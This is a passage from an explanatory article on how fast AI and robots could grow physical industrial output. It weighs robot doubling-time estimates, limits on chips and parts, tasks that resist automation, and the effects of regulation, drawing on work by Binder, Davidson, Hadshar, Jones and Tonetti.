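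The second is based on how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would take five months. But doubling the robot population that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, at very high cost, which raises the estimated doubling time to one or two years. The estimate then falls to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

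The agreement with Binder's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder was one of the people who suggested the first method to Davidson and Hadshar. They also call their note rough, and at one point they give the initial doubling time as "on the order of a few years", so a year is towards the fast end of their range.

They expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Judging by other industries, the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. In the third stage, very small machines would reproduce faster still, perhaps in days or weeks. The evidence is mostly biological. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that fast reproduction is physically possible, but not that anyone could design a machine that reproduces as quickly and also builds factories.

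### Why physical growth would start later than software progress

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate research and other desk work before manual work. Desk work leaves documents and recordings that a model can learn from, while comparable data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. An AI system can also do desk work entirely on a computer.

They also expect physical growth to be slower at first. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. They estimate that robot technology takes one to four years to double. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as they have trained it, but factories would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even after someone had designed a perfect one.

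Physical growth may be slower than software improvement but more certain to continue. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason, suggested by the von Neumann calculation, is that a robot factory can double its output by building a second factory of the same design. Software improves only if researchers keep finding better ideas, and these may become harder to find.

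### Could chips hold everything back?

Robots also need computing to control them, and its supply could be harder to expand than the supply of robots. Binder's central assumption is that matching a human brain takes a quadrillion calculations a second, as one published estimate suggests. On that assumption, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can control about 30 robots at once. That comes to roughly $14,000 per robot, half the price of the robot's body.

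The published estimate has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If controlling a robot took a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes, the cost would rise to $1.4 million per robot. Chips would then matter far more than motors or gearboxes, and growth would be slower than in Binder's test, which raised computing costs only tenfold. More efficient AI would reduce the cost, as it has in the past.

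The chip supply could run short even if each robot needed little computing, because advanced chip factories take a long time to build and start up, and they depend on a few makers of specialised equipment. When Binder added a start-up delay for chip factories and separate building delays for each industry, growth remained close to the earlier estimate. An economy can compensate for slow factories by starting more of them earlier, but only if the equipment makers can also expand. The input-output tables don't isolate this constraint, because they combine the specialised equipment with simpler machinery.

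Chips are therefore more likely to limit growth in the first few years than the long-run growth rate. In those years, demand for chips for robots would also compete with demand from AI systems that do desk work.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

Many economists expect far slower growth because they think some tasks will resist automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti call these tasks "weak links". They model an economy in which AI gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas, and fit the model to the historical record. In their model, accelerating growth makes output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

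Their result depends on how well a plentiful input can stand in for a scarce one. Suppose output depends equally on a machine task *M* and a human task *L*, and neither is a good substitute for the other:

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/M + 1/L}$$

If machine and human productivity both start at 1, output is 1. Making the machines ten times as productive raises output to 1.82, and making them a hundred times as productive raises it to 1.98. Output cannot exceed 2 unless people also become more productive or machines take over the human task. Jones and Tonetti find that machine productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity on the same kinds of task, so the human tasks increasingly limit output.

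Binder accepts that such tasks exist but expects them to limit growth only late, as in the example of one task in 20, because people freed from other work could take them on. That holds only if former drivers and clerks can do the remaining work. If the last tasks are repairing robot hands or adjusting chip-making equipment, retraining could take years.

The two sides also measure different kinds of output. Jones and Tonetti include services such as medicine and teaching, while Binder counts only physical production and argues that babysitters and lawyers have no effect on how fast factories can multiply. Physical output could therefore grow much faster than the economy as economists usually measure it.

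In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Coey also notes that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognized its main components ten years ago. A model fitted to past automation may not capture the effects of a machine that can learn almost any task. But it is based on evidence, and there is no evidence yet from an economy that has automated its last few tasks.

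Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) similarly objects that software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so making all of it free would help but would not transform total output. It adds that AI creates no land or natural resources. Binder's calculations address the point about resources better than the one about software. Even if all mining needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 per year, still a doubling every 17 months. But cheap software leads to growth on this scale only if it can control machines that do nearly all physical work.

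### Regulation and access to parts

A summary of Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a podcast with Binder, says output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) The series *The AI Industrial Explosion* supports a narrower claim, because the scenario in its third part with the shortest delays leaves out all the time companies spend on permits and other paperwork.

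Slow permits alone would not prevent rapid growth. With an average delay of two years for buildings, equivalent to about four years of construction, the economy in Binder's model doubles every 17 months. A ban on robots in certain jobs, or a limit on new power plants, would have a different effect because it would leave part of the economy unautomated or unable to expand.

Binder doubts that such restrictions would last. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build them in the next one, and if the United States held back, China would gain a much larger industrial base. In a simple example, two countries start out equal and could both grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second.

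This argument assumes that any willing country can get the machines. The magnet shortage of 2025 showed that one government can use licensing to stop another country's robot makers within weeks. Binder's model treats the United States as a closed economy that can make everything it needs, but the country relies on China for magnets and many actuator parts. A country with permissive laws but no industries making gears, magnets or chips would have to build those industries first or persuade its rivals to supply it.

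### Does capable AI imply capable robots?

All these growth estimates depend on robots that can do the physical work of an industrial economy. Binder argues that today's hardware is good enough for sufficiently capable AI to operate, but Inference Magazine expects full automation to require better touch sensors and actuators. AI could help invent these, but it would need physical experiments to do so.

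A programme run by ARIA, a British research funding agency, already supports some of that work, including materials that sense pressure across a whole surface, artificial muscles, and magnetic drives that would need no gearbox. An AI system could propose thousands of designs, but simulation is poor at predicting whether a soft sensor will survive a month of hard use. If a team needs ten designs, each based on the last one's failures, and each test takes a month, the work takes at least ten months however quickly the AI produces designs. Testing many designs at once would help if someone could make the prototypes.

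A reader of the article describes how growth might begin if both sides are partly right. At first, robots are too few and too limited to replace people in most jobs, so people build the factories and run the experiments that AI plans. Better robots, more energy and more computing power then speed up the next round of research, until the cycle can run without people. In this account, Binder's growth rates apply only to that last stage, and the models are little help in estimating how long the earlier stages would take.

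Poor durability could delay that point even if the robots were skilful enough. A $30,000 robot that wore out after a month would do only about $22,000 worth of work at $30 an hour, so investors would have little reason to build factories that run without people.
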